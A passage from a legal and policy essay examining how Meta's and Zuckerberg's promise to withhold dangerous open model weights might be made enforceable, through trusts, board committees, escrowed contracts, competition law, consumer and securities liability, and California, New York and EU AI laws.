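Meta could also give that right to an outside trust. The trust would hold one special share, and the charter would let the trustees appoint some of the directors. Section 242(b)(2) generally gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that weakens its rights, so Zuckerberg couldn't easily abolish the trust's powers. He would still have to agree to create them, because a charter amendment needs a majority of the votes, which he holds.

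Anthropic has had something similar, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023. The trustees own no stock in the company, and the trust's special shares were designed to let them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* credits Anthropic with doing more than many of its peers to make itself independently accountable. But Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026 with the trust in place, so having trustees doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its commitments.

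Anthropic's design also lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against trustees who go badly wrong, but for it to work at Meta, the company would have to exclude Zuckerberg's votes from the count. If the threshold were two-thirds of all votes, he would need only about 15 per cent of everybody else's to reach it.

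The power to appoint a few directors may not achieve much. If trustees chose three of thirteen directors, the other ten could outvote those three. The three would at least see the test results and could resign in protest, but a veto would let the trustees stop a release. Under section 141(a), the charter can take a decision away from the board, so the charter is the safest place for a veto held by outsiders.

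Trustees with a veto and no stake in Meta might be too cautious, like Rogoff's central banker. Limiting the veto to publishing weights would help, because Meta could still offer a wrongly blocked model on its own servers, and most of the public would lose little. Researchers and hospitals that need their own copy would lose more, so the trustees should have to give reasons within a fixed time and reconsider the model when the evidence changes.

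### Facebook's user votes

Zuckerberg has promised to share power before. In February 2009 Facebook users protested against new terms that seemed to give the company permanent rights over anything they posted. He withdrew the terms and promised users a say in future ones. Under the new system, a proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote. The result would bind Facebook if at least 30 per cent of active users took part and would otherwise be advisory.

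Facebook held three votes, and none came anywhere near the threshold.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms | 665,654 | About 60 million | 74% for the new terms |
| June 2012, privacy policy | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% against the changes |
| December 2012, changes that included an end to voting | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% against the changes |

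In Facebook's last user vote, 589,141 people opposed the changes and 79,731 supported them. Turnout was about 0.07 per cent, so Facebook treated the result as advisory and abolished the votes. It argued that the system had rewarded the number of comments over their quality, which was probably true, and very few users seem to have cared. Still, Facebook ended a promise less than four years old, against the wishes of nearly nine in ten voters, without breaking its own rules.

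The votes failed to bind Facebook largely because anyone who didn't vote helped Facebook get its way. Under the Class A clause, a shareholder who didn't vote would instead help keep the rule. Facebook's voting system could also be changed by the same procedure as any other policy, so a low turnout could end the system itself. An ordinary resolution or bylaw on model releases would have much the same weakness.

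In Meta's *Governance Innovation* (2025), the company describes the Oversight Board as its "first step" in developing industry-leading governance, and leaves out the votes.

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2020, is an outside panel that hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. It has 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations. Meta funds the panel through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so it can't immediately stop the members' pay over a ruling it dislikes.

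In 2023, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Neither decision broke its promise to the Board, which was to obey only rulings about posts.

Meta also writes the rules that its Oversight Board applies. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, told Lawfare that he thinks of the board's work as a bit like judicial review, with Meta's community standards in the role of statutes. The board can hold Meta to those standards and to human rights law, but Meta can change the standards. It did so in January 2025. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that Meta overhauled its fact-checking and moderation policies without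 asking the board. A coalition of campaigners called on the members to resign together.

The trust also does not secure the Oversight Board's finances permanently, because Meta decides whether to add more money. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* describes "dwindling investment" and reports that the board wanted to work with other companies, but that Meta had so far declined to move forward. A trust with a veto over model releases would need enough money at the start to pay for staff, computing power and outside tests for many years.

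Even so, the Oversight Board is better evidence in Meta's favor than the user votes. Meta created a body it couldn't fully control and has generally obeyed its binding rulings, including some embarrassing ones. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* treats the Board as an example of an AI company's existing ethics board. On 1 October 2026, the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

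The Oversight Board usually reviews a decision after Meta has acted. That works tolerably well for posts, which Meta can take down or restore, but not for model weights. The Board can overrule Meta on a single post but not on policy, while the directors in Zuckerberg's pledge would approve the policy but only review each release. To reliably stop a dangerous model, a body would need binding power over both the policy and each release, and would have to use it before the release.

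### Whether directors know enough to refuse

A fair objection to this approach is that company directors are not experts in AI or virology. Meta's directors include Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee on pay, nominations and governance, has worked mainly in finance and human resources at online businesses, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance*. If Meta's safety staff wrongly told the directors that a model was fine, the directors would have trouble explaining why it wasn't.

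Directors face the same problem with a company's accounts, which few of them could audit. After the Enron scandal, Congress made the audit committee of each listed company responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its outside auditor. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) makes its directors responsible for overseeing the auditor's independence and performance. A release committee could likewise hire a laboratory to retrain a copy of each model and report directly to the directors. Under section 141(e), directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert are generally protected if the expert is wrong. The same section protects them if they rely on Meta's own officers, so the rule should require an outside report.

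Meta may soon have more of these reports. In September it joined a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as part of a self-regulatory approach. Zuckerberg told Fox News afterwards that the companies' "direktioner" would review the auditors' reports, according to B.T.'s Danish account, *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). The Danish word usually refers to senior executives, so it isn't clear whether he meant the directors.

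Directors can also judge some things without scientific training, such as whether anyone retrained a copy of the model, whether the result crossed a limit they had already approved, and whether the people who ran the test have signed it. Muse Spark Open would have been a good time to ask, since Meta's announcement didn't mention any tests on retrained copies. If a rule barred Meta from releasing weights without satisfactory answers, the directors could refuse a release without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

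Expertise wouldn't guarantee good judgement either. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, knows far more about software than most directors, but he argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. A director can be independent of Zuckerberg and still share his view of the risks. A release committee would benefit from a member or two with experience in biosecurity and no investments in AI.

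Management could still get its way by giving the directors a 200-page report the night before a launch. Meta's guidelines already give the lead independent director some say over the information the board receives and the use of outside advisers, but the board can change those guidelines at any time. A fixed review period, such as 30 days, would give the directors time to question the testers. It would be more effective if Meta wrote it into the same charter clause as the rule on releases.

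## Contracts, agreements with rivals and liability for broken statements

A charter clause binds Zuckerberg only as long as other shareholders refuse to release him from it. A contract could give someone outside Meta the power to hold him to his promise and to take him to court if he broke it. He could also make an agreement with rival developers. Even without any agreement, he could face penalties for misleading the public.

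### Why the podcast promise isn't a contract

Under American law, a contract usually requires an exchange between two sides and terms clear enough for a court to tell whether anyone has broken them. On Patel's podcast, Zuckerberg made no offer and asked for nothing in return. A judge would also struggle to apply a test as vague as "not responsible".

Promises to the general public can be contracts, though. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in London that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and sued. The Court of Appeal made the company pay, because it had told readers exactly what to do and what they would get, and the deposit showed it was serious. Zuckerberg didn't ask the public to do anything in return for his promise, offer them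 a specific sum or set any money aside.

American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A researcher who turned down a better job because of what Zuckerberg said might try this argument, but Zuckerberg said it while explaining that he had not committed himself. The people with the most to lose from a dangerous release have probably never heard of the promise, so they can't have relied on it.

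### A contract that would bind

Suppose that Meta and Zuckerberg sign a contract with an outside body, such as a group of insurers that would have to pay out after a pandemic. It might have these terms:

1. Meta gives 45 days' notice before publishing the weights of any model that beats the median expert on an agreed set of biology tests.
2. A laboratory chosen by the insurers retrains a copy of the model and tests it.
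3. Meta may not publish if the retrained copy scores above an agreed limit, or if Meta has not given the laboratory what it needs to finish.
4. Arbitrators settle any dispute, and a court can order Meta to wait for their decision.
5. If Meta publishes anyway, Zuckerberg forfeits $2.5 billion of his own money. He has already placed it in escrow, which means that a neutral agent holds it and pays it out only on the agreed conditions.

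A test score is a crude measure of danger, but both sides can check it, and a year-long trial with novices would take longer than the notice period.

In the earlier example, the founder gained $2 billion by publishing a dangerous model, even after subtracting his share of the harm. If publishing also meant losing the bond, he would end up $500 million worse off, so he would withhold the model. He couldn't publish it unnoticed, because the release of a model's weights is public. If he kept his word, the bond would cost him much less. Assuming the escrow money sat in government bonds and he could have earned four percentage points more elsewhere, he would lose $100 million a year.

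It matters that the money is Zuckerberg's own because he owns only about 13.4 per cent of Meta. The company would have to risk about $18.7 billion for him to lose as much. If he eventually sold all his Class C shares, that figure would rise to about $37 billion.

American courts generally won't enforce an agreed sum meant to punish a breach rather than compensate the other side. A charity that lost nothing from a release would have trouble defending a claim to $2.5 billion. Insurers could more easily argue that the sum was a reasonable estimate of their own losses, which is one reason to choose them.

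A court order to stop the release would be better than damages. Courts grant such orders when money couldn't repair the harm, such as the harm from a release that nobody can reverse. The notice period gives the insurers time to ask for an order.

The US government has used a similar contract with its intelligence officers. Frank Snepp had agreed to let the CIA review anything he wrote about the agency, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from the book, although the government did not argue in the case that the book contained secrets. Lower courts had also ordered him to submit his future writing about the agency for review. If Meta skipped the notice or the outside tests, the insurers could likewise win without proving that the model was dangerous.

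Zuckerberg has no obvious reason to sign such a contract unless the other side offers him something. Insurers could offer lower premiums, and lenders could offer lower interest rates on loans for data centres. But lenders would mostly care about being repaid, and might ignore a breach that didn't threaten the loan.

### When both sides agree to drop it

The people who sign a contract can usually cancel it together, as Schelling's house buyer and the holder of his bet can. A clause banning changes doesn't prevent this. In a 1919 New York case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a clause forbidding a change "may be changed like any other".

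In the example, the founder would pay up to $2 billion for permission to publish without losing his bond. If the other side would suffer none of the harm, it gains nothing by refusing, so it might accept $1 billion. Both would be $1 billion better off, and everybody else would face nearly all of the $100 billion of expected harm. A larger bond wouldn't help, because he could buy permission for $1 billion even if he had $20 billion in escrow.

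Let c be the share of the harm that the other side bears, and G, s and H have the same meanings as before. The two can strike a deal to cancel whenever

**G > (s + c)H**

With a gain of $4 billion and a founder's share of 2 per cent, the two sides can strike a deal if the other side bears less than 2 per cent of the harm. If it bears 0.5 per cent, it would want at least $500 million, which he would pay. If it bears 5 per cent, it would want at least $5 billion, which he would not. For the promise to hold, the other side therefore needs to have a lot to lose, or care a great deal about people who do. A large insurer might qualify for some disasters, but only up to the limits of its policies. A national government has far more at stake.

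Requiring many signatories to approve any change would also make a deal harder to reach, because each could hold out for most of the money. Another method is to give outsiders rights under the contract. If a contract was meant to benefit someone and that person has relied on it, American courts generally won't let the original parties take the benefit away without that person's consent.

The forfeited money shouldn't go to whoever can waive the contract or choose the laboratory. An insurer short of cash might care more about getting $2.5 billion now than about a small chance of a pandemic later, and could pick a laboratory likely to fail the model. The escrow agent could instead pay most of the money into a vaccine fund, though a court might then find it harder to see the sum as compensation.

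Some changes would be sensible, for example if good defences had made the old test limit pointless. The contract could let the two sides raise the limit only if the laboratory confirmed in writing that the danger had fallen.

### If every developer held back

Meta could instead agree with other developers that each will withhold dangerous weights as long as the others do. This would answer the objection that a careful company only loses ground to reckless competitors. Whether the agreement would last depends on why Zuckerberg wants to release weights.

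Suppose again that he bears $2 billion of the harm and gains $4 billion by publishing if his rivals publish too. If he publishes mainly to keep up with them, their restraint might cut his gain to $1 billion, and he would withhold the model even with no breach cost. But if he publishes to attract outside developers, their restraint might raise his gain to $6 billion, because his would be the only good open model. The breach cost needed to stop him would then be $4 billion instead of $2 billion.

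The second case looks more like Meta's position in October, when it released Muse Spark Open into a market short of good American models. Rivals would notice a breach at once, but their natural response would be to publish dangerous models of their own. An agreement on open weights would therefore need a penalty other than more releases. It would also need to include the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models.

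In September 2026 Zuckerberg turned down a wider proposal for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published the plan on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported it that day. Zuckerberg replied on X that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He wrote of the delay to Meta's Muse agent, "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

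That refusal didn't break his promise, since Amodei's plan concerned the pace of development, not open weights. It might slightly strengthen the promise. If Zuckerberg believes each company should act alone, he can't easily argue later that Meta had to publish a dangerous model because others had. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he accepted that companies could pause development over safety concerns.

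Zuckerberg's reason for trusting each company is weaker. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, quotes him as arguing that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask". This gives Meta a reason to build obedient models, but someone making a biological weapon also wants an obedient model. He also mentioned "significant liability", but Muse Glimmer's Apache licence disclaims most liability to the people who use the model. A victim who never accepted the licence could still sue, but would have to trace the harm to a particular model and persuade a court to hold Meta responsible for a criminal's use of it.

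On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of agreement in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would accept limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't set the first limit, choose anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

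That is a little harsh on a first proposal. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", so it had at least given something up to be cautious. But unlike the insurers' contract, the proposal has no defined trigger, outside judge or penalty. It would also limit how capable models are rather than whether their weights are released, so a lab could stay within the limit and still publish weights that help people make weapons. The proposal is relevant to open weights in one respect, because Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and no developer can monitor the copies that people have downloaded.

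### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

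Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, whereas Altman said the companies needn't wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the risk and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They object to the agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

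Meta isn't a defendant. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg's reasons for declining closely match the plaintiffs' argument. So his refusal had a legal advantage, whatever his motives.

A pact to withhold open weights might be even harder to defend than a slowdown. Open models are often free, and several of the companies that would sign the pact sell access to closed ones, so a court could see it as an agreement among competitors to take a free product off the market. A good safety reason might not be an adequate defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. One of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety against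 lost competition.

Most of those experts opposed a special exemption for AI but wanted official guidance. One form is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

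The US government seems unlikely to grant an exemption soon. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Meta could avoid most of the problem by signing contracts with insurers or a government instead of its rivals. A shared test for dangerous models would also be legally safer than an agreement about who may publish what.

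### When a misleading statement is enough

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This may include specific claims to customers, but usually not vague boasts. Customers can also sue over specific claims. A judge recently found Anthropic's advertising about how much use its most expensive Claude subscriptions allow "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case continue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

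Facebook's privacy promises were specific. The FTC's eight-count complaint, announced in 2011, alleged that Facebook told users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted an order that became final in August 2012. The order prohibited it from misrepresenting users' privacy and required it to get their consent before overriding their settings and to hire an outside auditor every two years.

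In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting outside developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps. It separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook didn't stop the sharing until at least June 2018. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the promise about open weights, because Facebook had said it would stop giving outside developers something they valued and, by the FTC's account, continued for four years.

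Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle the charges, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The FTC could seek penalties because the 2012 order was already in place and Facebook was accused of violating it. Even that record sum might not deter a controlling founder. With his present stake, Zuckerberg would bear about $670 million of a $5 billion penalty, a third of the breach cost needed in the example.

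The rest of the settlement affected Zuckerberg more directly. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the board could remove its members. Only that committee, not Zuckerberg, could remove the officers in charge of the privacy programme. He also had to certify every quarter that Facebook was complying with the programme, and risked civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. A similar order on model releases would bind him far more tightly than his August pledge about independent directors. But Facebook accepted the privacy order to end a government case, and the order doesn't cover model weights.

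### Statements to regulators and investors

A company can also be fined for misleading a regulator. When Facebook sought European approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told officials that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

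The Commission could fine Facebook for negligence as well as deliberate lying, and it didn't need to show that the truth would have changed its decision. It left the merger in place, and the fine was well under 1 per cent of the roughly $20 billion Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. Facebook broke the rules by misstating what was technically possible. If it had truthfully told officials that it had no plans to match accounts, and later changed its mind, the Commission would have had a much weaker case.

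American securities law makes a similar distinction. Investors can sue over a false statement of fact that mattered to them, but they must generally show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless, and that it caused their loss. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague optimism, on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies further protection for predictions and plans. A company is generally not liable for such a statement if it labels it as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

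Zuckerberg's statement "If it's irresponsible, we won't" is vague and about the future. Investors might have a case if internal messages showed that he never meant it, but they would still have to show that the statement affected the share price. They would have a stronger case over a false statement about something that had already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had described misuse of user data as only a possibility when it knew that misuse had occurred.

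### Suing the directors

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users, shareholders sued in Delaware, accusing Zuckerberg and other directors of letting the company violate the FTC's 2012 privacy order. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) reported that they also claimed Facebook had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg personally.

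The shareholders originally wanted at least $7 billion. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the two sides settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. In April 2026 the court approved a $190 million settlement, less than 3 per cent of the original demand, and insurers are paying it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The money goes to Meta because the shareholders sued on its behalf. Zuckerberg's share of it, through his stake in Meta, is worth about $25 million before legal fees.

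Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the case as the first suit of its kind to reach trial since a 1996 ruling set out when directors are liable for poor oversight. Meta agreed to monitor privacy more closely, adopt a code of conduct for directors and make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If Meta extended that last change to AI, it would help anyone who wanted to report a dangerous model.

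Such a suit over open weights would be harder to win. Directors are most exposed to liability when they knowingly let a company break the law, and the 2012 order was legally binding on Facebook. Because Zuckerberg's podcast promise isn't legally binding, directors who let him break it might only have allowed a bad business decision.

### What the open-weights promise lacks

The table compares the statements that cost Meta money with the promise Zuckerberg made in 2024.

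| Statement | Audience | What someone could check | Legal duty | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users control who sees their information | Facebook users | What Facebook shared, and with whom | Consumer law and the 2012 order | $5 billion |
| Facebook can't reliably match accounts | European merger officials | What was technically possible in 2014 | Duty to give correct information in a merger review | €110 million |
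| Misuse of data might happen | Investors | Whether it had already happened | Securities law | $100 million |
| Meta won't open a model if that is irresponsible | Podcast listeners | Very little, because Meta judges | None specific to the promise | None |

Meta has since made statements that come closer to the first three. When it published Muse Spark Open, it told developers that the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. This claim was about something Meta had already done, and test records could show whether it was true. If Meta's own staff had found that the model had not met the thresholds, the FTC might argue that Meta had misled the developers who chose it, and investors might sue if the share price fell when this became public. Nothing suggests that the statement was false.

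Even then, laws against misleading statements would mainly protect people who heard the claim and acted on it. Someone who fell ill because a criminal had used the model would probably not have read Meta's announcement or owned its shares. A government could act for that person, but only if it had the power to demand the test results and stop the release in time.

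## Laws that limit release or enforce a company's own framework

Governments have begun to gain some of those powers. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

Whether Zuckerberg could escape a law by changing Meta's policy depends on who writes the rule. If the law makes a company follow its own published framework, Meta can rewrite the framework. If the law itself sets safety duties, changing the framework doesn't change those duties, though Meta can still argue about what they require. If the law lets officials forbid a release, Meta has to persuade the officials, beat them in court or get the law changed.

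### California: follow the framework you publish

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, mainly covers companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Meta's framework was voluntary when first published, but breaking it can now be illegal.

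The definition leaves out information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's model provides the same information, which removes one source of risk creep.

But each company decides what its framework requires. It must describe how it sets thresholds and uses outside testers, though it may set the thresholds high and rarely use the testers. The California Assembly's committee analysis noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and that its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

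A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait before using the new rules. Suppose Meta's framework blocks a release on Monday. The two officers who control the framework could approve a weaker version on Tuesday, and Meta could release the weights on Wednesday and publish the new framework and its justification four weeks later. California's attorney general could argue that Meta had to obey the published framework until it published a replacement, which seems the better reading of the law. Meta could avoid that argument by publishing the weaker version on Tuesday.

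SB 53 was already in force in April 2026, when Meta removed "stop development" and "do not release" from its framework. Meta called the new text more rigorous but didn't explain why it removed those phrases. If the law covered Meta by then, this was a weak justification, though the law doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs.

SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. This applies to open weights because the law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own framework. A company can no longer legally release a model above the threshold without publishing these summaries, although it can include them in a model card.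 Meta therefore didn't necessarily break the law by promising a full report on Muse Spark Open "soon".

The threshold may exclude the models Meta is most likely to open. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. It trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion. The estimate isn't conclusive because it leaves out reinforcement learning, but Muse Spark Open probably fell below the threshold.

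A company covered by SB 53 may not make a materially false or misleading statement about complying with its own framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This prohibition doesn't depend on the size of the model. If Meta is covered, the prohibition applies to its claim that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release.

The law may help most by protecting staff. Proving that Zuckerberg had broken his promise would probably require inside evidence, and employees who assess serious risks can now take it to the attorney general or a federal authority. Meta may not retaliate against them if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Meta must also share anonymous internal reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. Meta's own framework neither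 bans retaliation nor requires these reports to be shared.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and SB 53 gives no one the power to halt a release. The attorney general might seek a court order under California's general unfair competition law, which allows such orders against unlawful business practices, but would have to learn of the breach before the company released the weights.

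### New York: a ban that lawmakers removed

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta could not have avoided that prohibition by editing its framework.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article, including the ban, and replaces it with duties close to California's. Companies must still follow their own frameworks, but they may change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

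New York's law is stricter than California's in some details. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation, and a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement before deploying a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts but not safety, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A listed company has to name only those who own at least 50 per cent of it. Zuckerberg's economic stake is far smaller than that, so Meta might not have to name him even though he controls the company.

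A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add reporting requirements. It might, for example, require companies to report changes to their frameworks sooner, but it couldn't restore the ban on its own.

### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress can stop states from regulating a subject, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or pressure states in other ways.

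At the end of September 2026, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a pre-emption law by early December. SB 53 therefore remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January, but a federal law could still override both.

### Europe: duties that Meta can't rewrite

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would pass the European threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta reported for one of its Llama 4 models. The model is therefore much more likely to fall under the European law than under California's.

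Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate stays the same whatever Meta writes in its framework. The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The Commission decides whether a company has done enough, subject to review by the EU's courts.

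Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which are the ones Zuckerberg's promise is about. Muse Spark Open might not qualify in any case, because large companies need a separate agreement to use it, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with commercial restrictions of that kind. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should qualify.

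In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance and share with the Commission's AI Office. Özcan and colleagues note that, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the code steers them towards adding safeguards beforehand and giving users clear warnings.

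OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Refusing didn't free Meta from Article 55, and a company can reasonably decline to accept more than the law requires. But the code would have committed Meta to withholding a model under criteria that a regulator had seen, which is close to what Zuckerberg had promised on the podcast.

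The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores such a demand. If Meta's staff rated a retrained model as moderate risk, the Commission could run its own tests and disagree.

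Meta might still avoid these duties by excluding the EU from a model's licence. Its licences for multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. A similar licence could keep much of the Act from applying to a release, but it wouldn't stop people in Europe or elsewhere from obtaining a copy.

### What the penalties would cost

The table compares the largest penalty under each law with Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. The last column gives Zuckerberg's share of the loss, assuming he bears it in proportion to his stake.

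| Law | Can Meta escape by rewriting its framework? | Maximum penalty | Time Meta takes to earn it | Zuckerberg's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly | $1 million per violation | Under 3 minutes | $134,000 |
| RAISE Act | Mostly | $3 million per repeat violation | About 8 minutes | $402,000 |
| EU AI Act | No | 3% of worldwide turnover, about $6 billion | 11 days | About $810 million |

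In the earlier example, the founder gains $4 billion by releasing a dangerous model and bears $2 billion of the expected harm, so breaking the promise must cost him at least another $2 billion to deter him. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is one four-thousandth of his gain. The attorney general would have to prove about 15,000 violations before Zuckerberg's share of the penalties reached $2 billion.

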